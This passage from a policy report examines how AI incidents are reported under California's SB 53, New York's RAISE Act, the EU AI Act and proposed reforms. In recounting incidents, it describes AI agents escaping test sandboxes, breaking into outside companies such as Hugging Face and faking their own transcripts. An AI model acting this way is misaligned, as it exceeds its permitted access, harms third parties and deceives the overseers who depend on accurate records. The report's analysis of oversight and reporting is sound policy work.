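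The effect on colleagues is the same whichever account is correct. Dutch air traffic controllers apparently reported less after prosecutors charged some of their colleagues. An OpenAI researcher who isn't sure what the three did wrong may decide to tell an outside evaluator as little as possible. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised that employees who were overruled on a disclosure could take the matter to senior leaders. That promise covers disagreements inside the company, but Korbak's account concerns contact with people outside it.

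No count shows whether the dismissals affected incident reporting. OpenAI could publish how many suspected incidents its employees flag each month and how many of those it decides not to disclose. A sharp fall in flagged incidents after October 9 would support the three researchers' fear, though it could also mean that the models were behaving better.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer access. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These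 groups publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator who can read transcripts as they come in makes it harder for a developer to miss an incident or keep one secret, but much depends on the terms of access. An agreed scope kept METR from examining how OpenAI had responded to the warnings in May and June. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have. It works at these companies by agreement and has already admitted to worrying about whether developers would invite investigators in future.

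### Laboratories that publish nothing

Until July 2026, Anthropic had disclosed none of the four break-ins that its models had carried out since January, so to outsiders it looked like a developer with no incidents. Anthropic says it had not checked for any. In August, OpenAI also appeared to have had no incident involving the German wiki, although it apparently knew about one.

A laboratory that has published no incidents may not have looked for them, may have found some without disclosing them, or may have models that stayed within their limits. It might also run fewer risky tests or have weaker models. Ranking it as safer than OpenAI could reward it for not looking, and calling it secretive would assume incidents for which there is no evidence. Edmondson faced the same problem with the hospital units that recorded the fewest errors, and she needed an independent observer to interpret the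 low counts.

A developer with a clean record could show that the record is accurate by searching its test runs, as Anthropic did in July, and publishing the result even if it found nothing. It would have to state how many runs it had searched, over what period and with which models. Casar was still asking Anthropic for some of those details in September. Someone outside the company would also need to check the search, since Anthropic's first attempt covered 141,006 runs and missed a break-in.

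## Reporting rules for AI, and ways to combine protection with accountability

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report some incidents to a government office, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary practices, which are the only ones of these measures that clearly cover near misses.

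### The rules on paper

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another authority within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

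The office may not learn much from these reports. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) says a developer need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it arose from internal use, and a short description. SB 53 does not let the office demand a technical investigation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the public will see only yearly totals. The first totals are due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

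SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this protection as a way of enforcing the rest of the law. The law gives the company confidentiality but no immunity. Its "safe harbor" applies only to developers that follow an equivalent federal rule instead, and it spares them duplicate paperwork without excusing an incident.

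New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that an earlier version of the bill also required reports of incidents that had only the potential for serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, so it probably covers fewer near misses than its sponsors wanted.

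The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. According to LawAI, legislators wrote the definition of that term for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, so a break-in that damages no physical object fits it poorly.

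The European Commission has tried to fill this gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches, both in its guidelines and in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed. The Commission's examples include a model copying itself out of a secure system, so LawAI argues that "cybersecurity breaches" covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That reading is sensible, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether near misses count, or whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

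The US federal guidance has the widest scope but no legal force. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents, and to open a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's faulty test setup would have been a near miss under this guidance if someone had noticed it before a model used it to reach a real company.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US federal guidance |
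|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls |
| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Probably few | Unclear | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | None that binds |
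| Who sees the report | Emergency services office, which may pass it to other officials | State officials | AI Office, which may share it with US regulators | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Protection | Exemption from public records law; ban on retaliation against employees | No general immunity for the company | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | No legal immunity |

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

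At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
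- A catastrophic risk comes true, with about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but they injured nobody and caused no known damage on that scale, so only the last category could apply. It might, because some of the agents faked their own transcripts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Officials could still decide that the faked transcripts did not show enough added risk of catastrophe. LawAI objects that no developer can make that judgment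 with confidence.

Legislators chose the high threshold when they weakened a requirement to report hacking so that it applied only if someone was physically harmed, according to San Francisco Public Press. A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit makes sense for a theft of payroll records, but in this case the company's own models carried out the attack.

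Nobody can easily tell whether developers obey even this narrow duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A zero in the state's first yearly total could mean either that no incident qualified or that developers didn't report those that did.

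### Plans to change California's law

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger AI safety rules, including a shutdown requirement like one in a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies published their recommendations in November. One recommendation includes both wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

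Each proposal is reasonable, but together they could discourage reporting, because a developer would be sending its reports to a government that could use them to close it down. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) named in its headline the two companies that had disclosed the most incidents. An executive at a company that has disclosed less could conclude that reporting incidents makes a company a target.

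On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order so agencies could prepare before any bill passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

### Where the proposals disagree

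GovAI and LawAI both want developers to report near misses and what models do during training, testing and internal use. They differ on how to define the duty and what should accompany it.

LawAI prioritises events that anyone with the records could recognise. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's evasion of its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carried out on its own, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. Many events that GovAI might call near misses would count as incidents under this list. For other near misses, LawAI would let the developer judge whether they matter to public safety, so a developer that prefers not to report them could decide that they don't.

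LawAI would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The emergency services office could compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, but it proposes testing safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. Denmark took a similar approach with pilots in 2001, when it required them to report incidents but gave them secrecy and immunity. LawAI supports a milder version for Europe. The AI Office could say that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

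The industry has argued for keeping the exchange of information about near misses voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Forum warns that broad mandatory rules would give officials more reports than they could handle and produce inconsistent data. It also expects companies to tell one another less if doing so requires them to tell a regulator.

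Gene therapy provides some support for the first warning, because researchers largely ignored a rule that required them to report every serious illness immediately. But the events of summer 2026 give little reason to rely on voluntary exchange alone. The Forum's members had agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious risks, including models acting autonomously. In May 2026, OpenAI saw its agents reaching the internet without permission, but Anthropic began searching its old tests only in July, after OpenAI's public announcement. Either OpenAI did not share what it saw in May, or sharing it did not prompt a search.

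### What nine other industries suggest

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory systems generally cover severe harm, and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. This is close to the Forum's position, but Wei and Heim see no reason near-miss reporting could not be mandatory, provided it carries no punishment.

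Voluntary systems depend on companies taking part, and companies may not join even when the system is modelled on a respected one. The US railroad regulator set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, run by NASA, which also runs the one for pilots. Only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programs also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI.

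Mandatory systems fail when companies can argue about what the rule covers. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents it wanted, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts of it even when the thief also took the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. These cases are a reason to prefer LawAI's observable events to SB 53's test of "materially increased" risk.

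Wei and Heim find that agencies without regulatory powers usually run the systems meant for learning, partly because people trust these agencies more. A regulator may also not want reports that make its own oversight look poor. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need separate systems. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) likewise proposes combining mandatory and voluntary channels with one for the public.

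### Two inquiries after a military aircraft accident

The US military separates learning from accountability by investigating a serious aircraft accident twice. The Supreme Court described the Air Force's method in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), a case about a pilot, Richard Hoover, who was badly hurt in 1973 when he ejected from an F-106 after its engine failed. The Air Force promised witnesses in the safety investigation that it would use their statements only to prevent accidents, and they spoke without taking an oath. A separate "collateral" investigation took sworn testimony that could support lawsuits, claims and discipline. Hoover sued the makers of his ejection equipment, who asked for the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

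The Air Force now calls the two bodies a safety investigation board and an accident investigation board. The safety board usually works first, then hands over its factual evidence but not the confidential statements or its own analysis. The accident board has to interview the witnesses again, and they can refuse to incriminate themselves. Its report is public. In one such report, an accident board found that the Osprey program office had not passed on its earlier assessments of gearbox risks.

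| Material | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage, flight data and maintenance records | May use | May use |
| Statements made under a promise of confidentiality | May use | May not see |
| The safety board's analysis and recommendations | Produces them | May not see |
| New testimony from the same witnesses | Not needed | Gathers its own |
| Use for discipline or lawsuits | Forbidden | Allowed for the evidence, but courts may not treat the board's opinion on the cause as evidence |

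Statements get more protection than physical facts because a pilot who has made a mistake might well say less if a lawsuit could follow. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected confidential statements but allowed the release of what Air Force mechanics had found in the wreckage. The court reasoned that the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit the mechanics' work.

### Could AI incidents have two inquiries?

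An AI incident can leave much better factual evidence than a crash, because the developer may have a transcript of everything the agents did. Under the Air Force's rules, both inquiries would receive these transcripts. Only statements from staff would be confidential, such as an OpenAI engineer's account of why a test continued after the warnings in May and June. METR had to leave that subject out of its investigation. A confidential inquiry might get a frank answer, and a public one could still investigate the same question using emails, logs and sworn testimony. The testimony would probably be less informative, since company lawyers would advise employees to be careful.

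The military also has advantages over a civilian government. A crash is hard to hide, and the Air Force owns the wreckage and can order its own people to cooperate. The two inquiries into an AI incident could start only after somebody had detected and reported it, and the company under investigation would hold most of the evidence. LawAI's powers to compel records would help once officials knew about a case, but they would be little use for a near miss that nobody outside the company had heard of.

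Companies that fear lawsuits could also keep fewer records, so a government would have to specify which data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for logs that nobody can alter without being detected. Those logs need protection from the AI agents as well as the staff.

A company might try to hide embarrassing documents by handing them to the confidential inquiry. The law could prevent this by protecting only what people tell the investigators and leaving existing documents open to the public inquiry. The protection for American hospitals has the same limit, since it doesn't cover patients' medical records.

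Investigators whom everyone trusts would be harder to find. Few people understand these systems well, and many of them move between companies, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but a permanent investigating body would need rules about them, like the two-year wait that the FAA proposed for its inspectors after the Southwest Airlines case.

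The military system protects witnesses but not aircraft programs. After the crash off Japan in 2023, the services grounded the whole Osprey fleet for about three months. Holding two inquiries into an AI incident might make engineers more willing to speak, but their employer would still have just as much reason to fear that the findings would stop its program. The method is therefore better suited to serious incidents that are already known than to near misses known only to the developer.

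### What each design does to the developer's choice

AI developers can often fix a fault in secret, for example by closing a gap in their own test environment. In the earlier payoff example, the highest risk of cancellation at which a developer who can do this will still report depends entirely on the expected penalty for concealment.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen. Suppose a program is worth $10 billion to its developer and concealment is certain to be discovered. The fine is then 0.01% of the program's value, so the developer does better financially by staying silent if reporting has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of ending the program. The $10 million maximum in the original draft would have raised that threshold only to one in 1,000.

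The EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million, which raises the limit to about 1.5%. If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the limit falls to about 0.15%. Better detection can therefore matter as much as a larger fine, which is a good argument for preserved logs, outside evaluators and powers to investigate.

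IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another way to increase the penalty for concealment. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. If the developer in the example had deposited $500 million and had a 50% chance of losing it for concealment, the limit would be about 2.6%. IAPS also proposes safe harbors from legal liability arising from reporting.

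| Design | Chance that a report ends the program | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Little change | Slightly higher |
| California's plan for wider reporting and shutdown orders | Higher, unless the law limits the use of reports | Higher if independent checks find more |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Little change | Higher, where the duty is clear |
| Federal guidance | Little change | Little change |
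| GovAI's near-miss duty and safe harbors | Lower, if the safe harbor covers orders to stop | Higher |
| LawAI's observable events and investigations | Little change, or higher if findings lead to orders to stop | Much higher if detection improves |
| Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing | Low, because regulators need not learn of the event | No change |
| IAPS's advance payment and safe harbor | Lower, if lawsuits are the main threat | Higher |
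| Two inquiries | Little change | Higher if the public inquiry can compel evidence |

The Forum's plan makes reporting safe mainly by keeping reports away from anyone who could stop a program. LawAI's plan penalizes concealment but offers a worried developer little reassurance. GovAI's plan comes closest to both making reporting safer and penalizing concealment, though much depends on what its safe harbors would cover.

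### Promising not to stop a program

A government can promise not to punish a company for the act of reporting, but this protects the company less than it seems to, because the government can still shut down a program over what the report reveals. Suppose a developer reports that its agents keep escaping, and the government shuts the program down for that reason. The government has kept its promise, but the developer would have been better off staying silent, at least until someone else discovered the escapes.

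A promise to pause and repair first would be more useful, especially if the state limited the length of the pause and let the developer resume once the repair passed an independent test. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA already recommends a similar sequence, in which developers verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent.

Suppose that such a pause costs 2% of the program's value and that a report never leads to cancellation. In the earlier example, reporting is then worth about 96. Silence is worth 90 if the fault stays unrepaired, so the promise not to cancel is enough to make reporting worthwhile. But silence is worth 98 to a developer that can repair the fault in secret. Even if that developer fully believes the promise, it will report only if concealment also carries an expected penalty of about 2% of the program's value, or $200 million for a $10 billion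 program.

The promise can't be fully credible anyway, because California's next legislature could repeal it. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the sponsor is tempted to break her promise to save money. A governor would face stronger pressure after a frightening report, because voters would blame the governor for any accident that followed.

The federal government also has a trust problem. According to Hoefer, the White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process for developers to report incidents. In March 2026, the same department had moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over contract terms, according to LawAI. The dispute had nothing to do with incident reports, but it gives Anthropic an obvious reason to wonder how the department would use one.

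Legislators could make a promise more believable by writing it into a statute and requiring a judge to review any shutdown order within days. They could also have companies send near-miss reports to an agency that cannot order a shutdown, much as pilots send reports to NASA when only the FAA can penalise them. That agency would still need permission to pass on reports of imminent danger, and companies would want to know exactly which reports this exception covered. The agency could reassure companies by publishing how many reports had led to a pause and how long each pause lasted, although the first few companies would have to report before those figures existed.

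A government should not make the promise to a developer that cannot contain a continuing danger to other people, whose repair has already failed an independent test, or that hid an incident or destroyed evidence. These exceptions will probably discourage some of the most alarming reports, so officials will also need evidence from the companies that AI agents attack and from evaluators who can read the developer's logs.

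Near misses are where the promise costs the public least. Nobody has been hurt, and a short pause is often enough.
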